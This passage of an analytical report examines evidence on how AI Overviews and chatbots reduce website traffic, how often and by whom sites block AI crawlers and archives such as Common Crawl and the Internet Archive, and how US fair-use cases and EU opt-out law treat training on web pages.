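*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) reports a second randomised experiment that also found a drop of about 40 percent. It also estimates that AI Overviews appeared on about 40 percent of American searches by mid-2026, more than double Pew's share from March 2025. If those searches would otherwise have produced as many clicks as the rest, websites would lose about 16 percent of their clicks from Google in the United States (40 percent of 40 percent). The true loss is probably smaller, because overviews tend to appear for questions that a short answer can settle. It will also vary a great deal between sites,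 because a two-sentence answer can replace the gardener's advice on when to prune more easily than it can replace an investigative report or a long tutorial.

These experiments are strong evidence that a summary can replace a visit to a website. But they concern search products, and Google could produce the same effect without Common Crawl or a training corpus.

### English Wikipedia before and after AI Overviews

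Wikipedia publishes traffic data for every article, which allows a test over months instead of weeks. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States several months before most other countries. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared English articles with the same articles in other languages, before and after the U.S. launch. If the English versions lost more traffic than the others, the overviews were the likely cause.

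The paper's February 2026 version compared 52,262 English articles with their Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions and found that AI Overviews reduced daily traffic to the English ones by about 15 percent, a figure that has since been widely repeated.

That estimate looks too high, because the method compared changes in the number of views rather than percentage changes. The English articles averaged about 1,458 views a day before the launch, and the Portuguese ones about 102. If readers everywhere had simply used Wikipedia 10 percent less, the English articles would have lost about 146 views a day and the Portuguese ones 10, and most of the difference would have been counted as Google's effect. The paper's averages suggest that this happened. English traffic fell by 16.6 percent, while traffic to the four comparison languages together fell by 13.5 percent. Relative to those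 languages, English traffic fell by only about 3.6 percent.

A later version of the paper uses a different method and gives much lower figures. It counts only visits from search engines and compares percentage changes in English with those in German and French, using roughly half a million articles in each comparison. English search visits fell by 5.45 percent relative to German and 4.82 percent relative to French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that this amounts to 100 million fewer visits a month.

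A loss of about 5 percent is consistent with the experiments. If overviews appeared on 18 percent of searches and removed 40 percent of the clicks from those searches, sites would lose about 7 percent of their search visits. English Wikipedia's loss could be smaller because many of its readers are outside the United States and did not see overviews at first.

The estimate still depends on which language English is compared with. The later version finds a loss of 16.5 percent against Japanese, though over a shorter period and with a very different readership. English also differed slightly from the control languages before the launch. The researchers calculate that the German and French results would hold up if later disturbances were up to 40 and 35 percent as large, respectively, as the biggest earlier one. Disturbances as large as the biggest earlier one could therefore account for the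 result. Some loss is likely, but 5 percent is a rough estimate.

Wikipedia is also one of the sources that AI summaries cite most often. These citations may have brought it some visitors, but fewer than it lost.

### What happened to publishers that blocked AI crawlers

If AI crawling drives readers away, publishers that block AI crawlers should do better than those that don't. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, tested this with 30 large news sites, including CNN, the BBC and The New York Times. Starting in mid-2023, most of these sites blocked at least one AI crawler in robots.txt. Because they blocked on different dates, Zhao and Berman could compare sites that had just blocked with similar sites that had not.

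Blocking was followed by less traffic, not more. How much less depends on the version of the paper.

| Version | Estimated fall in visits | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 23% | Monthly visits, compared with sites that blocked later |
| February 2026 | 10% | Weekly visits in the 12 weeks after blocking |
| April 2026 | 7% | Weekly visits in the 6 weeks after blocking, compared with sites that blocked later or never |

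The 23.1 percent in some trade coverage comes from the first version. PPC Land, which reported that figure in January, attributes the change to 7 percent to weekly instead of monthly measurement and an updated method. The April version, retitled *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, uses data only through May 2024 so that the arrival of AI Overviews doesn't distort the result. Its 7 percent figure should replace those from earlier versions.

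The April estimate is imprecise. Data from SimilarWeb, which estimates website traffic, put the fall at about 7 percent, with a plausible range from under 1 percent to about 13 percent. A panel that records American households' desktop computer use gave a similar figure, which a drop in bots could not have caused. But the panel is small, and its range includes no effect.

Only the largest publishers show the pattern. Among publishers ranked 51st to 100th by traffic, the fall was about half as large and could easily be chance, and among those ranked lower the estimate was positive. The first version of the study found that human visits to mid-sized news sites rose by about 60 percent after they blocked, but editing a text file is unlikely to have caused so large a rise. Because the results vary so much with publisher size and method, something else may have been affecting traffic at the same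 time. The study offers no guidance for a site as small as the gardener's.

Zhao and Berman think publishers that block AI crawlers lose readers mainly because they lose exposure. If an AI product stops mentioning a publisher, fewer people remember to visit its site directly. They think lost clicks on chatbot links matter less, since such clicks were rare in the period they studied. A Northwestern University project found that only 5 of 143 news sites received 100 or more visitors from ChatGPT and Perplexity between July and November 2024, according to Digiday's *From hype to reality*.

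The exposure explanation doesn't fit the timing or scale of the fall well. Blocking GPTBot doesn't change existing models, so a fall within six weeks would have to come through products that look up live pages. CNN had about 130 million visits a week in 2023, and it seems unlikely that it would lose 7 percent of them, or 9 million, because chatbots mentioned it less. Blocking also doesn't reliably stop the mentions. PPC Land cites a 2026 study by BuzzStream, a marketing software company, in which 70.6 percent of top news sites that blocked ChatGPT's live retrieval bot still appeared among AI citations.

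To test whether the fall was a coincidence, the researchers assigned false blocking dates at random. They ran three tests of 50 draws each, and no draw produced as large a fall. They also checked that most publishers changed nothing else in robots.txt at the same time. But a publisher could have changed its paywall, marketing or use of social media in the same months.

Even if the 7 percent figure is right, it doesn't show that AI crawling is good for publishers. The study compares publishers that block AI crawlers with those that don't, while AI products keep using articles from the publishers that don't block them. A newspaper that blocks crawlers still loses the readers who accept a chatbot's answer, and also loses any mention in that answer. It might be better off if every newspaper blocked them, or if no chatbot summarised the news, but no publisher can test that alone.

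*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* describes the same trap in Google Search. Since 31 August 2026, any site has been able to withdraw from AI Overviews without changing its place in ordinary results. A site that withdraws loses the clicks it got from being cited in the overviews, and may lose more if its competitors stay. Staying can therefore make sense even for a publisher that would prefer the overviews not to exist.

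The study offers large publishers no evidence that blocking crawlers brings back readers, at least in the first weeks. Blocking may still make sense as a way to reduce server costs or strengthen a publisher's position in later licence negotiations.

### When news traffic fell

The timing of the wider decline in news traffic might show whether chatbots or search summaries caused it. Zhao and Berman's February version found no significant fall in news traffic relative to large retail sites until August 2024, three months after Google launched AI Overviews across the United States. After that month, news traffic fell by 13.2 percent relative to those sites. This timing would be evidence against the idea that models trained on news drew readers away soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

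The evidence became less clear in April, when a revised analysis dated a break in traffic to early 2023, when fewer people went directly to news sites but visits from search held steady. Google also changed how it ranks websites in August 2024. News traffic varies with elections, wars and social media trends, and retail traffic is a poor guide to these effects. The decline is probably real, but its timing isn't enough to identify the cause.

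### Questions and edits that people no longer contribute

Volunteer-run sites need visitors because some visitors become contributors. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public, is the clearest case of harm from a trained model alone. ChatGPT could not open web pages when it launched, so every answer it gave a programmer came from its weights.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release. The paper compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) also found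 fewer questions on Stack Overflow but no comparable decline in Reddit communities. People may go to Reddit for company as well as answers, and a chatbot is a weaker substitute for company.

Stack Overflow might have declined even if AI developers had not scraped it. Models also learn programming from code, manuals and many other sites, so a chatbot trained without Stack Overflow would probably still have answered many of its users' questions, though perhaps less well. No experiment has compared chatbots trained with and without the site. The people who wrote its answers can fairly object that their work helped build the product that replaced them, but leaving their work out might not have saved the site.

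There is less evidence about Wikipedia's editors. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) found in *Wikipedia contributions in the wake of ChatGPT* that popular new articles on subjects ChatGPT could write about well lost more edits and views than other articles. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point to earlier research suggesting that editors write more when more people will read their work. Fewer search visits could therefore lead to fewer edits, but their study doesn't measure this. Most readers never edit, so a 5 percent fall in search visits might have little effect on edits for some time.

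Open-model developers who depend on crawled pages would eventually lose too. If programmers take new problems to private chatbots instead of public forums, the chatbot companies can keep the conversations, but the solutions won't be on the open web for open developers to train on.

### From lost visits to lost income

Studies of visits are a poor guide to income because visits differ in value. Agarwal and Sen explain in ProMarket that visits can bring advertising, subscriptions, data about readers and lasting relationships. A visitor who would have subscribed is worth far more than one who might have looked up an election date, seen one advertisement and left. Nobody knows how many of the lost visitors would have subscribed.

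Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan roughly convert lost visits into lost advertising income by assuming that each lost visit is one lost page view and that a publisher earns between $8.99 and $30.81 per thousand page views. At those rates, losing 100 million visits a month would cost between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month. Wikipedia carries no advertisements, so the estimate applies to a hypothetical commercial site that lost as many visits. At the same 5 percent rate, the gardener, with perhaps 2,000 visits a month from search, would lose 100 visits, worth between 90 cents and $3.08. That is less than many hosting bills, but a site that depends entirely on short answers could lose a much larger share of its visits.

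Publishers can also change how much they earn from each visit. Zhao and Berman found that news pages carried about 50 percent more advertising and tracking code than if they had followed the trend at retail sites. The added code may have replaced some lost income while making pages slower and more crowded. Job postings for editorial roles did not fall relative to postings for other roles at the same publishers. This is weak evidence against a sudden collapse in newsroom budgets, because job postings don't measure layoffs.

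Individual publishers report heavier losses. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for a 70 percent loss of advertising revenue. Helen Havlak, publisher of The Verge, told Michigan Public that much of the fall in her site's Google traffic coincided with the rise of AI Overviews. Publishers know their own accounts best, but they cannot see how many visits they would have had without the summaries. The hardest-hit sites also attract the most reporting.

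Some accounts also blame AI for declines that began earlier. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025 and that the company cut 21 percent of its staff. Google launched AI Overviews across the United States more than two years into that period. Several articles blame the overviews for harming the travel blog The Planet D, but UCLA Anderson Review reports that the blog lost half its traffic, while *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports that it lost 90 percent before it closed.

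A survey by Digital Content Next, the publishers' association that sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, gives a more typical figure. Its median member received 10 percent fewer visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. The association campaigns on this issue, and the survey counted visits, not revenue. To measure the effect on income, researchers would need publishers' accounts from before and after the summaries appeared, and the same records from comparable publishers whose readers did not see them. Publishers rarely release such records, though some may have to disclose them in their lawsuits against AI companies.

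## Who loses access when sites block crawlers

Blocking AI crawlers may not win back any of a publisher's readers, but it changes who can collect its pages. Most owners who block want to stop OpenAI or another large company. Their rules also block Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, which reduces access for the people who depend on them, while Google's main crawler can still visit almost all sites.

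### How quickly sites began to refuse

OpenAI announced its training crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023. The Data Provenance Initiative's audit (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured what sites did next. It covered 14,000 web domains that supply C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three popular corpora made from Common Crawl. It used old copies of each domain's robots.txt file and terms of service to track changes month by month from January 2016 to April 2024. A site's text counted as restricted if its robots.txt file barred the crawlers of at least one listed organisation from the whole site. The list included five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

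In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the tokens in the three corpora came from restricted sites. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7 percent. Among the sites that supplied the most text, the share rose in a year from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent. For the news sites in that group, it rose from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent. A developer would have to leave out this much of the text if it collected the same pages again or applied the new rules to its old copies. The existing corpora did not shrink, because they already contained the text.

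Many more sites refuse crawlers in their terms of service than in robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues found that the two often disagree, with some sites forbidding crawling only in their terms and others only in robots.txt. Sites that allow only non-commercial use often block some or all crawlers in robots.txt, including academic ones, because the file cannot express that condition. In the audit, 4.5 percent of websites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic says are not its crawlers, but not ClaudeBot. Their owners probably meant to block Anthropic's crawler and used the wrong name.

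The researchers forecast that robots.txt rules would restrict another 2 to 4 percent of all tokens by April 2025. Fan and colleagues removed 8 percent of a different corpus based on robots.txt files from January 2025, which fits that forecast. Most later studies count sites instead of tokens, so their results don't directly extend the audit's figures.

### Ordinary sites and leading sites

*Who sets the consent signal?*, by Marcin Lawenda, is one of the largest recent counts of sites that opt out of AI training. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists taken from Common Crawl, and reached 3,445,751 sites. Only 45,837, or 1.3 percent, opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic.

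Other groups of sites refuse crawlers far more often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* checked the world's million most visited sites in September 2025. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, publishes a running count of 504 publishers in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. Press Gazette reports on almost 100 of the biggest British and American news sites. By contrast, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, by Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), sampled young software and finance companies.

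| Sites counted | What counts as refusing | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| German sites | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.7% | Lawenda |
| 569 start-ups | Blocks at least one training crawler | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |
| Czech sites | Any opt-out from AI training | 3.8% | Lawenda |
| Million most visited sites | Blocks GPTBot | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Thousand most visited sites | Blocks GPTBot | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
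| German sites among the world's top 10,000 | Any opt-out from AI training | 31.3% | Lawenda |
| 504 news publishers | Blocks GPTBot | 38.1% | IPTC |
| Almost 100 top news sites | Blocks at least one of six training crawlers | 79% | Press Gazette |

These figures are compatible because popular sites, and sites that earn more from their text, are much more likely to refuse crawlers. In Lawenda's five countries, sites on a worldwide popularity list opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. A start-up's site is mostly marketing that the company wants people to find. Among the million most visited sites, only 4 percent of shops block GPTBot, compared with more than 14 percent of news and politics sites.

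The 79 percent is also a loose measure, since it counts any publisher that blocks at least one of six crawlers. In IPTC's wider group, half the publishers block no AI crawlers and a quarter block more than 20. The biggest publishers tend to block many.

How much text a developer loses depends on where the text comes from. Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 12 percent of C4's tokens come from news and nearly half from the websites of organisations and individuals. Few ordinary sites restrict crawlers, so opt-outs cover more than a quarter of the leading domains but only about 5 percent of all the text. A developer that honours opt-outs keeps most of its corpus but loses a large part of its journalism. Experiments so far have found that the effect on the model's quality is small except in medicine.

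Sites can also refuse crawlers at the server without listing the block in robots.txt. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites, changing only the name the software gave. Between 18 and 28 percent of sites refused when it gave the name of an AI crawler or assistant, depending on the name, compared with 0.5 percent when it gave the name Firefox. For assistant fetches, 88 percent of the refusals had no corresponding rule in robots.txt. A count of robots.txt files can therefore seriously understate how closed popular sites are.

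### Delegated consent

Often the site's owner didn't write the robots.txt line opting out of AI training. Shop platforms, hosting companies and security services generate robots.txt files for thousands of customers, and some put an opt-out in every file. Lawenda calls these opt-outs delegated consent.

Lawenda compared each robots.txt file with the templates that platforms use to see how many opt-outs were defaults, which apply unless the site owner changes them. Defaults accounted for 78 percent of opt-outs on the Czech list and 71 percent on the Slovak one, but only 15 to 20 percent in the other three countries. Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs come from Shoptet, an e-commerce platform that began adding a line to its shops' robots.txt files around August 2026 to allow search and refuse AI training. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82 percent to 0.84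 percent, close to the German rate.

Website owners rarely change default settings. The Polish e-commerce platform IdoSell blocks AI crawlers by default, and 95 percent of the Polish shops that use it block them. About 60 percent of Czech shops on Shoptet also refuse AI crawlers. On Squarespace, where owners have to find the setting and turn it on, 0.19 percent have done so. Cloudflare offers its customers a ready-made robots.txt file that refuses AI crawlers, and at most 2.1 percent of the sites it serves in the five countries use it.

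The 95 percent figure is not the share of Polish shopkeepers who object to AI training. Many have surely never opened that settings page, and in those cases the signal reflects the platform's view. Squarespace's 0.19 percent is a poor measure of how many owners object for the same reason. If the gardener built the rose site on Squarespace, the pruning guide is open to crawlers. If the gardener also sells rose bushes through Shoptet, the shop probably refuses them, though the gardener may have chosen neither setting.

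Developers treat the absence of a rule as permission, although few site owners chose that default. Supporters of open crawling could argue that developers should ignore default blocks because nobody chose them, but by the same reasoning developers shouldn't treat the absence of a rule as permission.

A stronger objection is that a platform may guess wrong about what its customers want. Common Crawl tells businesses that they gain from being in training data, and a small shop might agree if someone asked. Shoptet's default allows search and leaves the preference for AI answers unset, which reduces the risk that shops become hard to find, but it still sets a training preference for all of them. A default is weak evidence of what owners want if it is disclosed and easy to change, and no evidence if they have never heard of it.

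Since July 2025 Cloudflare has asked the owners of newly added domains whether to block AI crawlers, and their answers would be better evidence of what owners want than robots.txt files are. Even those answers would not always come from the copyright holder, because a site's owner often doesn't hold the copyright in everything on it. In the EU, where opt-outs have legal force, it is still unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the copyright holder's decision.

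### What a list from Common Crawl leaves out

Lawenda's national rates are probably too low because the domain lists came from Common Crawl's archive and so rarely include sites that block CCBot. The same problem affects much other research on the web.

Slovakia's registry publishes every registered .sk domain, which made a check possible. Lawenda drew 10,000 at random and reached 7,787. Of those, 4.30 percent opted out, compared with 2.94 percent of the sites that were also on the Common Crawl list. The list missed about a third of the opt-outs. Nearly all of the difference came from sites that block CCBot, which made up 2.75 percent of the sites missing from the list and 0.35 percent of those on it.

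Cloudflare's ready-made file contributes to the gap because it blocks CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Of the 47 Slovak sites in the sample that used the file, 46 were missing from the list. Owners who use it to keep out AI companies also block an archive that linguists and historians use, and may not know it.

The error should be larger for groups that block CCBot more often. Researchers who used only Common Crawl's archive to estimate how open news sites are would study mainly the outlets that allow its crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti avoided this problem in their main figures by fetching robots.txt files themselves, but their history since 2023 relies on the copies in Common Crawl's releases, which covered on average about 409,000 of the million sites.

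### Archives caught by the rules

Among the 504 publishers in IPTC's count, CCBot is the most blocked crawler, ahead of GPTBot. Two years earlier, Longpre and colleagues found that C4's leading sites barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 percent of tokens and CCBot from 13.3 percent. The two studies used different sites and measures, so they don't prove that Common Crawl is now blocked more than OpenAI. But news publishers now clearly treat CCBot as an AI crawler, although Common Crawl also serves people with no interest in AI.

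Publishers have good reason to treat it that way, since blocking GPTBot achieves little if OpenAI can download the same articles from the archive.

The case for blocking the Internet Archive is weaker. This nonprofit library has saved more than a trillion web pages since 1996, and anyone can look them up in its Wayback Machine. In January 2026, reporters at Nieman Lab, a journalism research centre at Harvard, found that 241 news sites barred at least one crawler linked to the Archive. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that the number had reached 382 by May, including 342 local news outlets, nearly all of them American.

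Some of that increase comes from the reporters' method. Between January and May they added the Archive's Heritrix crawler to their list of names and checked more robots.txt files by hand, so the rise of more than 50 percent reported in heise's *Fighting AI training* overstates how many sites changed their rules. The count also includes sites that bar only "ia_archiver-web.archive.org", a name the Archive says its Wayback Machine doesn't use. Those publishers tried to refuse the Archive but may not have blocked it.

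A few parent companies made most of these decisions. USA Today Co. owned about 80 percent of the sites counted in January, and by May the list included papers from five of the seven largest local news companies in the United States. The editor of a small-town weekly may have had no more say than a shopkeeper on IdoSell. The practice has spread to Europe, where El País and Le Monde bar the Archive's crawlers, but heise found no German site on the list.

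The publishers restrict archives because AI companies could use them to get the text. The Guardian limited the Archive's access to its articles after finding in its logs that the Archive visited its site often. Robert Hahn, who runs its licensing, told Deck and Tameez in January that the Archive's API, which lets software request data in bulk, was "an obvious place" for AI companies "to plug their own machines into". Hahn considered the Wayback Machine less risky because its data is less well structured. The Financial Times blocks every bot that tries to collect its paywalled articles, including the Archive's.

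No news publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. Mark Graham, who runs it, says that the Internet Archive limits bulk downloads, works with Cloudflare to watch for bots and allows people to use its collections only for scholarship or research. Publishers still have some reason to worry, because European open-model projects, including HPLT, already build training text partly from the Archive's crawls without having to get around these limits. "Research" can include training a model and publishing it for anyone to use, and a publisher that objects has no setting that would block this while still letting historians in.

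That risk is uncertain, but the losses are fairly concrete. Journalists are among the heaviest users of the Wayback Machine's local news collections, and more than 200 of them signed a petition asking publishers to let the Internet Archive crawl their sites. One signatory, who covers several counties in New York State, relies on old stories from papers that have closed. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* notes that courts cite the Archive and that reporters use it to prove that an article changed after publication. A publisher's own archive doesn't help with that, and it may disappear if the publisher closes.

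Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026) likens these publishers to a newspaper that forbids libraries to keep copies. The comparison leaves out that the Wayback Machine shows pages free to anyone online, including readers who would otherwise hit a paywall, while a library lends its copies to people who come in. Saving articles now and opening them to the public years later would address much of that concern, but it wouldn't help a reporter check what an official said last month.

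Blocking the Archive also makes it harder to study how sites restrict crawlers. Longpre and colleagues got their month-by-month history of home pages and terms of service from the Wayback Machine. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used its snapshots to follow how reputable and unreliable news sites changed their rules from 2023 to 2025. A researcher who repeats this work in a few years may find that the most restrictive publishers have the least complete records.

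### Researchers who crawl for themselves

A few rules name research tools. In IPTC's count, 16.7 percent of publishers refuse AI2's crawler, AI2Bot, compared with 13.4 percent that refuse the crawler of DeepSeek, a far larger developer. Publishers also refuse Scrapy, a free toolkit many students use to learn scraping (17.9 percent), and news-please, an open-source program for collecting news articles (8.1 percent).

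Most sites still admit unknown crawlers. Longpre and colleagues worried that site owners would tire of listing crawlers by name and block them all, and some do. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 4 percent of the million most visited sites bar even Googlebot, presumably because they bar all crawlers. But none of the 569 start-ups did so, and in the five countries that Lawenda studied, counting blanket bans as opt-outs raised the highest opt-out rate only from 3.82 to 4.03 percent. When Chen, Chen and Karray sent requests under the name of an unknown research bot, servers refused them on 5.7 percent of popular sites, about a quarter of the rate for requests using the names of AI crawlers.

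These tests fetched only a few pages per site, and a crawler that requested thousands would be blocked more often. Still, they suggest that a historian with a small crawler that identifies itself honestly can read most of the web. Researchers who can't run a crawler, or who need pages as they were in the past, lose more. They depend on Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, and a researcher who starts crawling today can't collect last year's pages.

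### Whether blocking weakens the largest companies

Publishers might be justified in blocking crawlers despite the side effects on others if blocking hurt the biggest AI companies most. The evidence on whether it does differs from company to company.

Site owners block OpenAI more often than any other company. In the 2024 audit, 91.5 percent of the sites that barred any organisation on the researchers' list barred OpenAI, compared with 52 percent for Meta and Cohere. Less well-known developers therefore face fewer refusals than OpenAI, but only if they can pay to run their own crawlers. OpenEuroLLM and others that rely on Common Crawl lose every site that blocks its crawler, CCBot. Owners block CCBot nearly as often as OpenAI's GPTBot, and news publishers block it slightly more often, so these small developers lose about as many sites as OpenAI does but lack the means to replace the text.

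OpenAI can also regain access by paying publishers. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, The Washington Post and Le Monde allowed its crawlers but blocked those of other AI companies, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing deals. For those publishers, blocking works as a bargaining tool that favors companies able to pay.

A company that can prove its identity has another advantage. Chen, Chen and Karray sent requests under the name Claude-User from their own addresses, then had Anthropic's real Claude fetcher request the same pages. The real fetcher received 77 percent of the pages that sites had denied to the imitation. Sites are right to be suspicious of impostors, but their suspicion favours recognised vendors. A new AI company that hasn't persuaded Cloudflare and similar services to recognise it could get less access by naming itself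 truthfully than by hiding its identity.

Google is in the strongest position, because Googlebot collects pages for ordinary search and for AI products in one visit. Chowdhury estimates that Google sends roughly 88 percent of the visitors that websites receive from other platforms, so most sites could not bear the loss of visitors if they refused Googlebot. Longpre and colleagues' audit found that leading sites barred Google Search's crawler from 1 percent of their text and OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 percent. Sites can refuse some of Google's AI uses, and 8.9 percent of the million most visited do so with Google-Extended. But Google still collects their pages, and they have to trust it to respect the choice.

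Cloudflare, which has a commercial interest in the question, estimates that Google can reach about twice as much information as the leading AI companies. Blocking seems to explain only a small part of the gap. Among the million most visited sites, 10.6 percent block GPTBot and 4 percent block Googlebot, so Google can visit about 7 percent more of them than OpenAI can. Even among the top thousand, where a quarter block GPTBot, a crawler that no site blocked would reach only a third more sites than GPTBot. Most of Google's lead must therefore come from crawling more pages on sites that allow both, unless the sites that block OpenAI have far more pages than the rest.

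Blocking therefore adds somewhat to Google's advantage, but did not create it. The gap could widen as more sites block AI crawlers by name, because sites that block OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl today usually still allow Googlebot.

Companies that crawled early also benefit from the pages they collected privately before sites blocked crawlers. Nobody else can now get those pages, and the companies don't have to give them up. Newcomers can still download old pages from Common Crawl's archive, even if the sites have since barred CCBot. But a developer that applies current opt-outs to pages collected earlier, as the Apertus team did, trains without text that its less scrupulous rivals keep.

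## Whether legal rules and payment could serve both sides

Blocking scrapers most helps companies that already have licences, old copies of the web or a search engine too important for sites to block. Legislators, judges and payment companies could in principle share the gains more evenly by settling who may train on a page without permission and who must pay its owner. So far American courts have decided only narrow cases, European law gives owners a right to refuse but no right to payment, and payment schemes mostly reach large publishers.

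### Fair use in American courts

American judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use, which needs no permission: the purpose of the copying, including whether it uses the work in a new way; the nature of the work; how much of it the copier took; and the effect on the market for the work. The same test applies to a university and to OpenAI, but if courts find that training is not fair use, only OpenAI can afford to buy much of the permission it would need.

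By December 2025, copyright owners had filed more than 50 suits against AI developers in the United States, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Times Sues Perplexity AI in Latest IP Case* (2025). Two of those suits produced rulings on generative AI that June. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) recounts. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies.

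*Kadrey v. Meta* matters more to open developers because it concerned Llama, whose weights anyone can download. Meta had trained it partly on pirated books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the 13 authors who sued made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the facts before each judge, so neither gives other developers much protection.

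Chhabria thought the authors had neglected their best argument, market dilution. Even if a chatbot never repeats a line of the rose guide, people could use it to write thousands of new rose guides that make the gardener's hard to find. Under the dilution theory, this harm weighs against fair use because the model learned to write such guides from ones like the gardener's. Copyright owners normally have no claim against a rival who writes a different guide on the same subject, but Chhabria thought models were different because they can write so much so quickly. Alsup rejected the theory and compared the complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write, which also produces competing books.

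Most websites would find dilution hard to prove. The gardener would have to show that she lost readers to generated guides, and not to a better-known site or a change in Google's ranking. The strongest evidence of lost visits is the 40 percent fall in clicks when Google shows an AI Overview, but that product reads live pages, so the fall does little to show harm from training. Open-weight developers would also have a problem, since they can't limit what people generate with downloaded weights.

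Publishers also argue that unpaid training costs them licence fees. Chhabria considered this circular, because every unpaid use costs the owner a fee they would have liked to charge. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), the trial judge in Thomson Reuters's case against Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, disagreed and held that harm to a potential market for training data was enough. Each licensing deal adds evidence that such a market exists, and the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, relies on these deals in its brief against OpenAI.

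On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the ruling against Ross, which had used Westlaw's summaries of points of law to build a competing search tool. It was the first decision by a US appeals court on fair use and AI training. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross's tool found existing court opinions and generated no new text, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges carefully distinguished the case from generative AI.

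Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) presents the copyright owners' reading. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. For example, "Prune climbing roses in late winter" is probably unprotected for that reason. A general model such as Olmo competes less directly with any one site than Ross did with Westlaw, but a chatbot trained mainly on one publisher's recipes would closely resemble Ross.

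*New York Times v. OpenAI* could come closer to settling the question for web pages. The Times sued in December 2023, and the court now hears its case together with those of other publishers. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news plaintiffs claim rights in 10.8 million works and that in early November both sides were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The US government told the judge that training shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports the publishers' response that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles.

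The Wikimedia Foundation asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It thinks training the models behind ChatGPT is likely fair use, but doesn't think the same when the chatbot fetches pages and reproduces them in its answers. This distinction fits the evidence on lost visits better than either party's position. It would also suit open-model projects, which need text for training and mostly don't run answer services.

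If OpenAI loses, it could owe $8.1 billion or more for 10.8 million works, because American law normally sets damages of at least $750 for each registered work. It would owe much less if the court counted each day's newspaper as one work. Universities, libraries and archives don't owe these per-work damages if they reasonably believed that their copying was fair use. This protection covers only copying, not distribution, so it would help a university that trained a model more than an archive that published the text.

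### The European right to refuse

European law applies a general rule instead of weighing factors in each case. A 2019 directive allows text mining unless the copyright holder has opted out "by machine-readable means". The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these opt-outs, and legislators meant this to cover models trained elsewhere and offered in Europe. The Act exempts most open-source models from some documentation duties but not from this one, so a university that releases a general-purpose model must respect the gardener's opt-out, just as OpenAI must.

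The gardener gets a refusal with legal force at almost no cost, which American law doesn't offer. It is less clear which refusals count. Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* found that in the five countries it covered, more than 93 percent of opt-outs were robots.txt rules for named AI crawlers or a robots.txt line about AI use. TDMRep, a protocol designed for this legal purpose, was the main method for at most 1.73 percent. Among sites that blocked crawlers by name, between 20 and 42 percent, depending on the country, named only one company's crawlers. A court could read a rule against GPTBot as a refusal of all AI training or of OpenAI alone, and on the second reading every other developer could still use the page.

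The directive's research exception, which owners can't override, lets universities and libraries keep copies securely but doesn't clearly let them publish the copies. This is partly why projects such as HPLT are unsure whether they may share their text.

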